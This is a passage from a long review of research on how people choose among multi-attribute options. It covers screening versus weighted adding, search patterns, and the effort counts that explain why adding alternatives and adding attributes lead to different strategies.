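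This last result complicates the usual account, because the lexicographic rule has no cutoffs and so involves no screening. In the eight-apartment table, it selects C, which has the best rent score but fails the commute cutoff. So when people respond to more alternatives with a noncompensatory strategy, they can either drop the unacceptable ones or directly choose the one with the best value on a single attribute.

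### How quickly people adjust

If the number of alternatives itself triggers the change, the same person should search differently when the set grows and go back when it shrinks. Meißner, Oppewal and Huber (2020), in *Surprising adaptivity to set size changes in multi-attribute repeated choice tasks*, tested this with eye tracking. People made eight choices in a row from sets that grew, shrank or stayed the same size. They adapted fast and almost completely, both in how much they searched and in how far they concentrated on certain information. The one exception was that they kept searching by attribute as the sets grew. These results contrast with earlier work, which had described people as "sticky adapters" who carry their search habits from one choice to the next.

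An experiment with 64 undergraduates at the University of Warwick found more carry-over from earlier sets to later ones. The students chose from sets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 gambles. Half the students started with the smallest set and half with the largest. Each gamble was a box on the screen. Clicking on the box showed one random payout for two seconds, and students could take as many of these samples as they liked before choosing the gamble that would pay them real money. With larger sets, they took more samples in total but tried a smaller share of the gambles and took fewer samples from each. Students who had started with the smallest set sampled more throughout, although the gap in samples per gamble was narrower for larger sets.

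The two results are compatible if habit has more influence when information is slow to obtain. An eye movement takes almost no time, while each sample in the Warwick experiment took two seconds and revealed only one payout. Even in the Warwick experiment, students changed their search considerably from one set to the next. A fixed personal style of choosing could not produce such changes, so the size of the set seems to matter.

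### Why search by attribute is a poor sign of screening

Search by attribute does not by itself show that someone is screening. People who use elimination by aspects do search this way, going down one column of the table at a time. But in the 2016 holiday experiment, search by attribute was more common with two packages than with five, although screening has little point with two because rejecting one settles the choice.

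With two packages, people were probably using the additive difference rule, which is compensatory even though it produces pure search by attribute. Payne's review cites a similar idea from Edward Russo and Barbara Dosher, who argued that people often compare two options attribute by attribute because this balances effort and error well. The exception that Meißner and colleagues found in 2020 is consistent with this, since people who start with small sets get used to comparing by attribute and can keep doing so in larger sets for a different purpose.

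Meißner and colleagues (2016) found more search by alternative with five alternatives than with two, and the shape of the table cannot explain this result. With random search, the pattern index is higher for two alternatives than for five, whatever the number of attributes, so chance alone would produce more search by alternative in the smaller set.

In other experiments, the shape of the table may explain the whole effect. In *Physician Trainees' Decision Making and Information Processing*, Barnes, Hanoch and colleagues (2013) asked medical students and residents to choose a Medicare prescription drug plan for a hypothetical friend. Seventy people completed the experiment in Mouselab, choosing from either three or nine plans with six attributes each. They report that people compared plans within one attribute significantly more when there were nine plans than when there were three.

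The study's search index runs in the opposite direction to the one used here. Positive scores are labelled "alternative-based", but the example given of such a move goes from plan to plan within the premium column. With the sign reversed, so that positive scores do mean alternative-based search, the trainees scored +0.19 with three plans and −0.16 with nine. Opening cells at random would give about +0.43 and −0.23. The trainees' index therefore fell by 0.35, whereas random search would have lowered it by 0.66. Relative to chance, they searched more by attribute with three plans than with nine, so the reported shift is not good evidence that they began to screen.

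The trainees' choices also fit poorly with screening on cost. They picked the plan with the lowest estimated annual cost in 67 percent of choices among three plans and 33 percent of choices among nine. Annual cost was one of the six columns, so anyone who screened on it first would have kept the cheapest plan. Both rates were better than guessing, which would have found that plan 33 and 11 percent of the time, but many trainees must have chosen on some other basis. That is not always a mistake, since Bill also wanted a low premium, a low deductible and a company he could trust. After Barnes and colleagues adjusted for search pattern, reading time, numeracy and training, the odds of choosing the cheapest plan were still about 11 times higher with three plans than with nine. Search pattern made no significant difference.

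Stanley and Wedell found a similar disconnect between the direction of search and the choice when they studied decoy effects, in which an extra option changes how people choose among the others. For example, a product can gain buyers when a similar but clearly worse product appears beside it. Earlier research had linked such effects to the balance between moves by alternative and moves by attribute, but in Stanley and Wedell's data that balance did not linearly predict the size of the effects.

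According to Payne's review, James Bettman and Pradeep Kakkar found that people search in whatever direction the display encourages. In a supermarket, all the facts about a product are on its package, so shoppers read by product. They may still be screening. Someone who picks up a package, sees too much sugar and puts it back is using the conjunctive rule, which produces search mostly by alternative. Reading more about some products than others is therefore a better sign of screening than the direction of search.

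### Whether the rule changes or only the search

People may read more about some alternatives than others without having changed their decision rule. Kerstholt raised this objection, the main one to the research on screening. In her experiment, a weighted sum fitted people's choices about as well in the larger tables as in the smaller ones.

In *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, Johnson and Meyer (1984) had people choose apartments from sets of different sizes. They analysed what people said while choosing and fitted a logit model, in which an apartment's chance of being chosen depends on a weighted sum of its attributes. They expected the model to predict less accurately as processing changed with the size of the set, but the data did not support this.

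The Warwick gambles further support the objection. Students searched very differently with 32 gambles than with 2, but they still favoured the gambles that had paid best in their own samples. If anything, they did so more consistently with larger sets. The simplest explanation is that they kept one rule and applied it to less information about each gamble. However, the gambles came without a table of attributes, so students could not eliminate options by an attribute such as rent. The experiment therefore cannot show what people do when they have such a table.

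The strength of the objection depends on whether a weighted sum would predict choices badly if people did eliminate alternatives, and often it would not. For example, someone might choose the apartment that is best on the most important attribute and ignore everything else. If the four attributes have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and are unrelated, scores on the first attribute have a correlation of 4/√30, or 0.73, with the weighted totals. This person will therefore tend to choose apartments with high totals without computing them.

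Such a person would score about 0.8 on Kerstholt's measure of relative agreement, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5 for random choice. She would score about 0.75 with eight attributes weighted from 8 down to 1. These figures assume approximately bell-shaped scores, so they are only a rough guide to Kerstholt's three-level attributes. Kerstholt's participants averaged between 0.67 and 0.89. We would expect their steady agreement with a weighted sum if they had never changed their rule, but also if many of them were using a very crude one.

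Johnson and Meyer give the more direct answer because they had both kinds of evidence from one experiment. The attributes people used and the weights in the model changed with the size of the set, as they had predicted for noncompensatory choice. Only the expected drop in the model's accuracy did not appear. A likely reason is that the model's weights can reflect elimination. If people drop every expensive apartment, rent gets a very large weight and the model still predicts well, so a good fit is weak evidence that people are adding up attribute values.

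The success of linear models also depends partly on what researchers ask people to do. Kerstholt points out that many of these models come from studies in which people rate every alternative, whereas people making a choice need to find only one they accept. She cites Swedish housing research by Garvill, Lindberg and colleagues in which the models predicted people's ratings better than their choices. The researchers took this to mean that people simplify more when they choose. Someone rating eight apartments has to give each a number, so she cannot drop one after reading its rent.

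The strongest evidence that people change their decision rule comes from what they say when thinking aloud. A person who says "the rent is over my limit, so that one's out" is taking a noncompensatory step, while one who says "it would need to be much bigger to justify that rent" is weighing one attribute against another. Both could leave the same search record. In the apartment and job-candidate experiments, such remarks showed more elimination as alternatives were added. The remarks are imperfect evidence, since people may state a firm limit and then bend it, but they can indicate which rule a person used when the share of cells read cannot.

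Researchers can learn more from a search record than they usually do if they also consider the values people saw before they stopped reading. Someone who adds points can safely drop an apartment only when even perfect scores on its remaining attributes could not bring its total up to the leader's. Apartment A has 16 points from rent and could gain up to 60 from the other three attributes, for a possible total of 76, which is higher than any actual total in the table. A person who drops A after seeing only its rent has therefore not ruled out that it is the best apartment. This is evidence against a compensatory strategy, but it is not conclusive, because she may have been adding points and guessed that A's other scores would be average.

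Johnson and colleagues had 59 students each make 16 choices among four computers, plus two more that the researchers set aside to test their predictions. They used search records to infer which features each student required or avoided and which attributes the student used for ranking. The records covered how long the student spent on each feature and whether the student looked at it early or late. Adding the inferences to a linear model improved its fit and its predictions of the two remaining choices. The search records therefore contained some information about the students' rules or preferences that the linear model alone had not captured.

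The search records could have improved predictions even if every student was adding up weighted attributes. The simplest model in the comparison gave all students the same weights, while the records show differences between students, such as one caring about price and another about the processor. Every set also contained four computers, so the experiment does not show whether screening increases with the number of alternatives.

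Researchers could learn more from people's choices by designing the alternatives so that different decision rules lead to different choices. In the eight-apartment table, weighted adding leads to A and elimination by aspects to G. Someone who weighs everything should choose A when only A and G are available, and should still choose A when the other six apartments are present. If people chose A from the pair but dropped it from the set of eight because of its rent, a weighted sum with constant weights could not explain both choices. Researchers could also use phased narrowing, which requires people to reduce a set in stages and records which alternatives they drop at each stage. Because the method requires this narrowing, it is better suited to showing how people screen than whether they would have screened unprompted.

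## What people do when attributes are added

Someone might be comparing apartments by adding up four attributes when the listing site starts showing eight. Olshavsky's experiment suggests that she will probably keep adding up attributes but process them more selectively. She might never read the energy rating or the age of the kitchen, or she might read everything but give nearly all the weight to rent and commute.

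Unlike in screening, she keeps every apartment under consideration until the end. She chooses which attributes to use, looks them up for each apartment, weights and adds the scores, and compares the totals. She ignores the other attributes, so she loses the same information about every apartment.

### Using part of a long list

Payne cites studies from the 1960s and early 1970s, by Hayes, Einhorn, Jacoby and others, which generally found that giving people more information about each alternative made their responses more variable, their choices worse and their confidence higher. He attributes the greater variability to selective attention, which could also explain the worse choices.

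The four-apartment table from the beginning shows how this could happen. Suppose someone uses weighted adding with the usual weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, but considers only two of the four attributes.

| Attributes used | Apartment chosen |
|---|---|
| Rent and commute | B |
| Rent and size | C |
| Rent and quiet | C |
| Commute and size | A |
| Commute and quiet | A |
| Size and quiet | A |

If she attends to a different pair of attributes each time, she will choose three different apartments without changing her rule or her weights. In half of the cases, she will also miss A, which has the highest total on all four attributes. If she always used rent and commute, she would choose B every time, which is consistent but worse than her choice with all four attributes. So selective attention makes responses more variable only if the selection varies.

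It does not explain why confidence should rise, and Payne does not claim that it does. Confidence may not rise for everyone, since the men in Kerstholt's experiment were about as confident with eight attributes as with four.

### Four or eight attributes in full view

The best evidence that extra attributes can change the decision rule itself comes from *Strategy selection in decisions from givens* (Pachur, 2022). "Givens" are facts that people can see while they choose, not facts they must uncover or remember. Many researchers had assumed that people have little reason to use simple rules in such choices, because looking up a value takes almost no effort.

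Pachur first reviewed 28 studies in which people chose between two alternatives with all the information in view. The share of people whose choices best fitted a noncompensatory rule ranged from 0 to 81 percent. The high shares tended to come from studies that showed many attributes and used a different kind of value for each, such as shape for an insect's body and colour for its eyes. Because many attributes and different kinds of value usually occurred together, the review could not show which of the two mattered.

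He therefore varied both in one experiment. Eighty people, mostly students in Basel, saw 120 pairs of diamonds and judged which diamond in each pair was more valuable. Half saw four attributes, such as size and overall proportions, and half saw eight. Each attribute had two values, one good and one bad, and its importance appeared next to its name. The importance weights ranged from 0.9 to 0.6 with four attributes and from 0.9 to 0.2 with eight.

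Symbols stood for the good and bad values. Uniform coding used one pair of symbols for all the attributes, while varied coding used a different pair for each. Participants had to study the symbols until they got every attribute right four times in a row, and had to pass the same test again about half an hour later. They received no feedback on their judgments of the diamonds.

Pachur then compared each person's choices and response times with four ways of choosing: weighted adding, counting the good values, guessing, and take-the-best. Take-the-best is the lexicographic rule applied to two alternatives, where the most important attribute on which they differ decides the choice. People who use it should respond fastest when the diamonds differ on the most important attribute, because they can stop after comparing that one. Pachur assumed that people who add or count respond equally fast whether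 or not the diamonds differ on that attribute.

A second experiment, with 160 people in Berlin, had the same four conditions. The table shows the number of people in each condition whose behaviour best fitted take-the-best.

| Condition | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 attributes, both codings | 5 of 40 | 1 of 80 |
| 8 attributes, uniform coding | 6 of 20 | 3 of 40 |
| 8 attributes, varied coding | 12 of 20 | 5 of 40 |

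In experiment 1, the share of people using a single attribute per choice rose from 12.5 percent with four attributes to 45 percent with eight. This contradicts the claim that adding attributes doesn't change the decision rule people use. Pachur attributed the shift to the number of attributes and found no reliable effect of coding. But with only 20 people in each group, the difference between 6 and 12 people is too large to dismiss a possible effect of coding.

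Experiment 2 found a smaller effect in the same direction. With eight attributes, only 8 of 80 people used take-the-best, 63 used a compensatory rule and 9 seemed to guess. Pachur had given these participants breaks during the task and more practice with the symbols, and had changed the pairs of diamonds. With eight attributes and varied coding, they also took longer over each choice than the people in experiment 1. It seems that most people can still add up eight attributes if they know the material well and are willing to make the effort.

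However, they did not do it well. Pachur estimated how often people failed to carry out their rule and guessed instead. For people who used a compensatory rule, the median estimate rose from 0.08 with four attributes to 0.19 with eight in experiment 1, and from 0.08 to 0.29 in experiment 2. For those who used take-the-best, it fell from 0.08 to 0.06 in experiment 1 and rose from 0.04 to 0.14 in experiment 2, though very few people used that rule with four attributes.

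### Counting beyond four

Doubling the number of attributes should roughly double the time it takes to add them up. In experiment 1, people using a compensatory rule took more than three times as long with eight attributes as with four. In experiment 2, the median time for weighted adding rose from 4.5 to 13.3 seconds. Pachur concludes that people use a different mental process to combine eight attributes than to combine four.

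Pachur's explanation draws on research into how people count. People can tell at a glance how many objects there are, up to about four, which psychologists call subitizing. With more objects, they have to count one by one, which is slower and less accurate. Pachur suggests that people with four attributes see at a glance how many good values each diamond has, and that people with eight often have to count. Some of them avoid counting by using only one attribute.

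The subitizing explanation fits counting good values better than weighted adding, which most of the compensatory participants in experiment 2 used. Pachur argues that nothing in the theory rules out a weighted version, but he did not test for one directly. People also have to take in only the number of good values, which can be small even in a long list. If eight values are good or bad at random, 64 percent of diamonds have four good values or fewer. A sharper test would keep eight attributes on the screen and compare pairs of such diamonds with pairs that have five or more good values. If subitizing is the reason, people should decide quickly when there are four good values or fewer.

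The pairs of diamonds also differed between conditions. To tell take-the-best and weighted adding apart, Pachur chose the eight-attribute pairs in experiment 1 so that the two rules always led to different diamonds. With four attributes, the rules gave the same answer in all but 10 of the 120 pairs. As a result, the diamonds in the eight-attribute pairs were closer in value, with weighted totals that differed by about 0.3 on average, compared with about 0.9 for the four-attribute pairs. People usually need more time and make more mistakes when two options are nearly equal, so some of the extra time and errors probably came from the close pairs.

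In experiment 2, the diamond with more good values had the lower weighted total in all but one of the eight-attribute pairs. This could not happen with four attributes, because the weights were too similar for a diamond with fewer good values to have the higher total. Anyone who sometimes weighted the eight values and sometimes counted the good ones would therefore have appeared to make many errors. The experiments still show that some people respond to extra attributes by using only one, but they do not separate the effect of adding attributes from the difficulty of the pairs.

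### People who add quickly

Other researchers have found that people can combine several attributes very quickly. In *Multiple-Reason Decision Making Based on Automatic Processing*, Glöckner and Betsch (2008) suspected that many reports of people using simple rules under time pressure were due to Mouselab, because people in a hurry cannot open every cell, even if they could combine the contents. When Glöckner and Betsch showed all the information openly, people made choices consistent with weighted adding in about 1.5 seconds. In later work, they found that an extra attribute can shorten a decision if it agrees with the rest of the information, which is hard to explain if people process attributes one after another.

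In *Fast and effective*, Brusovansky, Glickman and Usher (2018) extended the finding from simple good and bad signs to numerical scores. Twenty-six people made 600 choices between two job candidates with scores on three, four or five attributes of stated importance. They took about 1.5 seconds per choice and picked the candidate with the higher weighted average about 86 percent of the time.

Atun, de Gardelle and Usher (2026), in *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions*, repeated this with 54 people in Paris. Scores ran from 1 to 9, and the weights were 3, 2 and 1 for three attributes, 4 down to 1 for four, and 5 down to 1 for five. People had 3, 4 or 5 seconds, depending on the number of attributes. They again needed about 1.5 seconds and were right 84 percent of the time. Atun and colleagues classified people by their choices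 in pairs where the candidate who scored higher on the most important attribute had the lower weighted average. In these pairs, 69 percent of people mostly chose the candidate with the higher weighted average when there were three and four attributes, and 63 percent did when there were five.

Adding attributes had a small effect even in this narrow range. In the pairs where the two rules disagreed, the average share of choices that followed the weighted average fell from 62 percent with three attributes to 57 percent with four and 56 percent with five. Differences between people were larger and fairly stable. Someone who mostly used one attribute in the easiest condition tended to do so in the hardest.

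The evidence for fast averaging is also mixed. In a second experiment with 63 people in another country, only 51 percent mostly followed the average when there were three attributes, and 40 percent when there were four. In the first experiment, people who relied on the most important attribute used less information but did not decide significantly faster than those who averaged.

Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, asked whether people change their decision rule when they think harder. In their online experiment, 128 people chose between two stocks using predictions from four experts, whose past accuracy was shown on the screen. Some were told to decide quickly and intuitively, others to take their time. The second group took 9.2 seconds on average, compared with 5.6 for the first, and chose slightly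 better, but both groups used about the same mix of strategies. Models in which people combine all the predictions fitted 87 percent of participants best. Simpler rules best fitted the other 13 percent, and one of these rules, counting the favourable predictions, is also compensatory.

### What separates the results

These experiments conflict only partly with Pachur's. Those whose number of attributes is known used at most five, and with four attributes, most of Pachur's participants also used a compensatory rule. The results disagree above that range, where the studies differ in several ways besides the number of attributes.

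- *The form of the values.* Job candidates had ordinary numbers, which adults have read all their lives. Diamonds had unfamiliar symbols, and people had to remember which ones were good. This may be why Pachur's participants needed about 4.5 seconds for four attributes when Atun and colleagues' participants needed about 1.5 for up to five, although Pachur's participants were also free to take their time.
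- *Feedback.* Atun and colleagues told people after every choice whether they had picked the candidate with the higher weighted average. This rewards averaging and gives people a chance to practise it. Pachur's participants had no such guidance.
- *Where the weights come from.* In an experiment by Bergert and Nosofsky, people learned from feedback which features made insects poisonous, and most ended up relying on a single feature. Atun and colleagues point out that during training one feature always led to the same answer as combining them all, so people had no reason to learn to combine.

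Pachur also cites a 2018 experiment by Bobadilla-Suarez and Love, which comes closer to testing long lists under favourable conditions. They told people to count the good values over seven attributes. People did this as well under time pressure as without it when every attribute used the same symbols, but they made more errors under time pressure when the symbols varied. Seven is well above the limit for subitizing, so a clear display may let people combine longer lists than Pachur's explanation allows. However, these people were told which rule to use and might otherwise have chosen a different one.

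No experiment reviewed here gives people eight ordinary numerical scores in full view, with stated weights and a free choice of decision rule. Until one does, the safest reading is that most people can combine up to about five familiar, openly displayed attributes. With eight, more people rely on a single attribute, and how many depends heavily on the display, practice and effort.

### When ignoring attributes becomes a different rule

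Someone who adds up the values of three of eight attributes and someone who uses only one both ignore most of the list. The first has narrowed her attention but still makes trade-offs, while the second has stopped making them. Comparing two diamonds with Pachur's weights shows where the first strategy turns into the second, with a plus for a good value and a minus for a bad one.

| Weight | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Total |
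|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond X | + | − | − | + | + | + | − | − | 2.4 |
| Diamond Y | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | 2.1 |

A person who uses only the first attribute chooses X. If she adds the values on the first two attributes, she still chooses X, by 0.9 to 0.8. If she adds the first three, she chooses Y, by 1.5 to 0.9, because Y's two good values together make up for its bad value on the most important attribute. If she adds all eight, she chooses X again.

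With one attribute there is nothing to trade off. With two there seems to be, but the second attribute can never overrule the first, because its weight is smaller and each value is simply good or bad. It matters only as a tie-breaker, just as under the lexicographic rule. The third attribute makes compensation possible. In general, when values are only good or bad, adding over the *k* most important attributes is compensatory with respect to the first one only if

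w₁ < w₂ + w₃ + … + wₖ

where w₁ is the largest weight. A person can also fail this condition without ignoring anything. If four attributes have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the last three sum to 7, so weighted adding over all four always leads to the same diamond as take-the-best.

When values come in degrees, two attributes can be enough for a trade-off. In the four-apartment table, C has a better rent score than B, but B has the higher total on rent and commute, 46 to 45, because its commute is better. Someone who reads only those two columns is still trading rent off against commute. So a person's strategy has, in effect, changed once the other attributes she still uses could not outweigh the most important one, regardless of how many she ignores.

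Pachur, by contrast, treats adding up values on only the four most important of eight attributes as noncompensatory, because a good value on an ignored attribute cannot make up for a bad value on the others. This definition is consistent, but it counts every case of skipped attributes as a change of strategy. Olshavsky's participants, who kept their rule and became more selective, would then have changed strategy. The contrast between adding alternatives and adding attributes would partly disappear because of the definition.

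Some of the apparent switches to a new rule in experiment 1 may also have been very narrow selective attention. When Pachur added a four-attribute version of weighted adding to his comparison, it fitted better than take-the-best for 3 of the 18 people he had classified as using take-the-best with eight attributes. It did not fit better for the other 15, but the two rules led to different choices in only 14 of the 120 pairs of diamonds. He did not test adding over two or three attributes. In the 80 pairs where the diamonds differed on at least one of the two most important attributes, adding over just those two would lead to exactly the same choices as take-the-best. Response times help only partly to distinguish the two rules, since a person who adds has to read the second attribute even when the first one differs.

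The opposite mistake is also possible. Atun and colleagues simulated people who base each choice on a single attribute, picked at random, with important attributes picked more often. Over many choices, their behaviour implies nearly the same weights as true averaging does. An analyst would conclude that these people trade attributes off, although they never do so in any single choice.

The simplest version of this strategy would find the better of two candidates only 73 percent of the time with three attributes, and most participants were too accurate to have been using it. A version in which people move on to another attribute if the difference is small would be right up to 83 percent of the time. To test this version, Atun and colleagues looked at pairs in which the candidates differed a lot on single attributes but in opposite directions. Someone who uses one attribute should find such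 pairs easy and decide quickly. The participants who seemed to average were no faster on these pairs, which suggests that they were combining the scores.

Even people who choose by one attribute may not fully ignore the others. In the first experiment, participants who mostly followed the most important attribute were slower and less confident when the weighted average favoured a different candidate than that attribute did. This held after Atun and colleagues allowed for the size of the difference on the most important attribute. These participants had evidently taken in something about the other scores, although it seldom changed their choice.

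### Models of attention to attributes

Some recent models don't draw a sharp line between decision rules. In the model Forst and Glöckner favour, support passes in both directions between the experts' predictions and the two stocks. A stock that is ahead strengthens the predictions in its favour and weakens the others, until the pattern stabilises and the person chooses the leading stock. One number per person sets how strongly the better experts dominate. At a value of 1, each expert's influence is proportional to how far their accuracy exceeds chance. As the value rises, decisions gradually become more noncompensatory.

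The participants' average values were 1.7 under the intuitive instruction and 2.0 under the deliberate one. If adding attributes raised this value, people would gradually move from trading attributes off to relying on one, without switching rules. The experiment cannot show whether this happens, because every participant saw four experts.

Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, model attention more directly. Each attribute catches a person's attention with its own probability, independently of the others. They consider two rules for turning attention into choice. The multiplicative rule credits an alternative only for attributes on which it ranks first, and multiplies the probabilities. The additive rule averages attention across attributes and also counts second and third places.

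The two rules differ sharply when attributes are added. Suppose one apartment is the best on every attribute and a person has a 90 percent chance of noticing each one. Under the multiplicative rule, she chooses that apartment with probability 0.9⁴, or 66 percent, when there are four attributes, and 0.9⁸, or 43 percent, when there are eight. With eight, she keeps what she has or puts off the decision more than half the time. Under the additive rule, her chance of choosing the apartment stays the same, because her average attention is still 90 percent.

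Basu Mallik and colleagues describe a rule under which someone would turn down an apartment that is best in every respect because the site lists more of its merits. They interpret this as the mental load of going through many attributes, and compare it to window shopping. Their work is mathematical, so it shows what would follow from the rule but doesn't test whether people use it. Pachur, Atun and colleagues, and Forst and Glöckner all required a choice on every trial, so their participants could not put off the decision when the list of attributes was long.

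## Why the two responses differ

The standard explanation is that people switch to simpler rules when tables are larger to save effort. If this also explains why adding alternatives leads people to use elimination and adding attributes mostly doesn't, elimination should save more effort when alternatives are added than when attributes are.

### Counting mental steps

Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988), in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, measured effort in *elementary operations*, which are small mental steps such as reading a value, multiplying, adding, comparing two values, or eliminating an alternative or an attribute. Seven adults applied prescribed rules to tables of job candidates. A cell opened only if the rule called for it next, so the researchers could work out how many operations each choice required.

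Counts of operations, with a separate duration for each kind, explained 84 percent of the variation in choice times, compared with 75 percent for the number of readings alone. Both figures allow for practice and differences between people. The durations did not depend significantly on the rule, so it makes sense to compare rules by counting operations. There was also a hint that effort affects which rule people choose. In a final session without prescribed rules, the three people for whom arithmetic was relatively slow read more unevenly than the other four.

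Someone using weighted adding reads a weight and a score for every cell, multiplies them, adds up the products for each alternative, and compares each new total with the best so far. For *n* alternatives and *m* attributes, this takes

2*nm* readings + *nm* products + *n*(*m* − 1) additions + (*n* − 1) comparisons = 4*nm* − 1 operations.

For four candidates with three attributes, the total is 24 + 12 + 8 + 3 = 47. Alternatives and attributes are interchangeable in the formula, so doubling either one raises the count by the same amount.

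Elimination by aspects takes fewer operations, and the number depends on how many alternatives fail each cutoff. For example, if there are four apartments with four attributes and half of the remaining apartments fail each cutoff, the first cutoff leaves two apartments and the second leaves one.

| Step | Readings | Comparisons | Eliminations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the most important attribute from its weight | 4 | 3 | 0 |
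| Read its cutoff and test four apartments | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Set that attribute aside | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Find the most important remaining attribute | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Read its cutoff and test two apartments | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 11 | 4 |

That makes 30 operations. With eight apartments, the person needs a third round. The three rounds take 28, 16 and 9 operations, and setting aside two attributes adds 2, for a total of 55. With four apartments and eight attributes, she needs only two rounds, which take 26 and 19 operations, and setting aside one attribute adds 1, for a total of 46.

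| Table | Weighted adding | Elimination by aspects | Operations saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 apartments, 4 attributes | 63 | 30 | 33 |
| 8 apartments, 4 attributes | 127 | 55 | 72 |
| 4 apartments, 8 attributes | 127 | 46 | 81 |

This comparison is an original calculation that applies Bettman and colleagues' counting procedure to three new cases. It suggests that switching from weighted adding to elimination by aspects saves slightly more when the attributes double than when the apartments do. With four apartments, each extra attribute adds 16 operations to weighted adding but only 4 to elimination, because the person merely passes over its weight twice while looking for a more important attribute. With four attributes, each extra apartment also adds 16 operations to weighted adding, but about 6 to elimination.

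The result does not depend much on the assumption that half the apartments fail. If the first cutoff removed all but one apartment, the savings would be 96 operations for eight apartments and 100 for eight attributes.

### Whether the operation times change the result

Bettman and colleagues estimated that a multiplication takes 2.23 seconds, an elimination 1.80, a reading 1.19, an addition 0.84 and a comparison 0.09. With these times, weighted adding should take 84 seconds in the four-by-four table and elimination by aspects 26 seconds. Their participants took 77.5 and 26.1 seconds on average in tables of that size.

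The times for comparisons and eliminations are uncertain because people usually did both in the same choices. In the 1986 version of the work, Bettman and colleagues also estimated operation times from how long people spent on each attribute or each alternative. *Effort and Accuracy in Choice* (Johnson and Payne, 1984) took another set of times from research on arithmetic, language and eye movements. The next table shows how much elimination saves under each set of estimates, and under estimates of how effortful each operation felt.

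| Estimates used | 4 apartments, 4 attributes | 8 apartments, 4 attributes | 4 apartments, 8 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds, from whole choices | 58 | 119 | 135 |
| Seconds, from time on each attribute | 56 | 118 | 124 |
| Seconds, from time on each alternative | 49 | 104 | 110 |
| Seconds, from research on other tasks | 35 | 74 | 79 |
| Points of reported effort | 4.1 | 8.4 | 10.5 |

Doubling the number of attributes gives the larger saving in every row. The order would reverse only if a single comparison took at least two seconds, and the highest estimate is 0.45 seconds.

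Johnson and Payne's own simulation produced a similar result. They programmed a computer to choose among random gambles with two, four or eight alternatives and two, four or eight possible outcomes. An outcome roughly corresponds to an attribute, and calculating expected value is equivalent to weighted adding. Going from two to eight alternatives raised the number of operations from 9 to 51 for elimination by aspects and from 62 to 248 for expected value. Going from two to eight outcomes raised it only from 26 to 29 for elimination, but from 70 to 238 for expected value. The difference between the two strategies therefore grew by 144 operations with more alternatives and by 165 with more outcomes. Johnson and Payne expected the full calculation to become less attractive as the number of alternatives or outcomes grew.

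In a real apartment search, people do not have to look up their own weights and cutoffs. Without those readings and the comparisons of weights, elimination by aspects takes 16 operations for four apartments, whether there are four attributes or eight, while weighted adding rises from 47 to 95. With eight apartments and four attributes, elimination by aspects takes 37 operations and weighted adding takes 95. Elimination by aspects therefore saves 79 operations when the attributes are doubled but only 58 when the apartments are doubled, a wider gap than when the readings and weight comparisons are counted.

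People also report that extra attributes add proportionally about as much effort as extra alternatives. In Bettman and colleagues' experiment, average ratings of effort rose from 2.7 to 4.2 when the number of alternatives rose from two to four, and from 3.5 to 5.5 when the number of attributes did. Pachur found that combining eight attributes was slow and led to many errors, so effort may grow faster than the number of attributes. If people switched rules simply to save effort, extra attributes should trigger the switch at least as often as extra alternatives do.

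### The step from two alternatives to more

The effort explanation is more plausible if people who face two alternatives start with the additive difference rule. Payne's review mentions unpublished calculations by Eric Johnson for choices with six attributes. With six alternatives, the additive difference rule took far more effort than elimination by aspects, but with two it possibly took less.

Counting operations with Bettman and colleagues' procedure shows how this could happen. Suppose someone uses the additive difference rule to compare two apartments on six equally important attributes. She needs 24 operations: 12 readings, 6 subtractions, 5 additions and a final comparison. Elimination by aspects takes 17 operations if the first cutoff separates the two apartments and 32 if only the second does. With twelve attributes, the additive difference rule takes 48 operations, and elimination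 by aspects takes 29 or 56 in the same two cases. So even with twice as many attributes, neither rule clearly takes fewer operations.

With six apartments and six attributes, the additive difference rule takes five rounds and 120 operations. Elimination takes 59 operations if the cutoffs reduce the set to three apartments, then two, then one. Here, elimination saves effort when alternatives are added but not when attributes are added.

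This explanation works only if people have to search for the weights. Someone who knows her own priorities and limits can eliminate one of two apartments in 5 operations, or 10 if the first cutoff fails to separate them, so eliminating would save her effort even with two apartments. Payne's participants had to rely on their own priorities, yet they read the same amount about each apartment when there were only two. The calculation is therefore more relevant to laboratory tables with printed weights than to Payne's experiment, which started the debate.

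### What the same effort buys

These counts compare elimination with weighted adding over every attribute. But a person facing many attributes can also keep using weighted adding and consider only the attributes that matter most to her. If she uses four of eight attributes to compare four apartments, her count falls from 95 back to 47, assuming she knows her weights.

A person who ignores the four least important of eight attributes may lose little. If the weights run from 8 down to 1 and the attributes are unrelated, totals based on the top four have a correlation of 0.92 with the full totals. With equal weights, the correlation for any four attributes would be only 0.71. People should therefore be less willing to ignore attributes when all of them matter equally.

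Dropping alternatives is riskier than dropping attributes. Someone who discards four of eight apartments without looking at them has a 50% chance of discarding the best one. She needs some test to decide which to drop, and the easiest is a screen, which compares each apartment's score on one important attribute with a limit. Reading eight rents, checking them and rejecting four apartments takes 20 operations, and weighing the remaining four on four attributes takes another 47. The total of 67 is still well below the 95 needed to weigh all eight.

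This makes screening sensible but not necessary. A person with eight apartments could still use weighted adding for all of them, but with only two attributes, which takes 47 operations. With the usual weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and unrelated attributes, those totals would have a correlation of 0.91 with the totals from all four attributes. Using fewer attributes is therefore also a workable response to extra alternatives, and the people who did so when Timmermans added job candidates may have kept weighted adding in this way.

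The two responses differ because this way of saving effort stops working as alternatives are added. If a person limits herself to 47 operations, the number of attributes she can weigh depends on the number of apartments, not on how many attributes are listed.

| Apartments | Attributes listed | Attributes she can weigh with 47 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 |
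| 16 | 4 | 1 |

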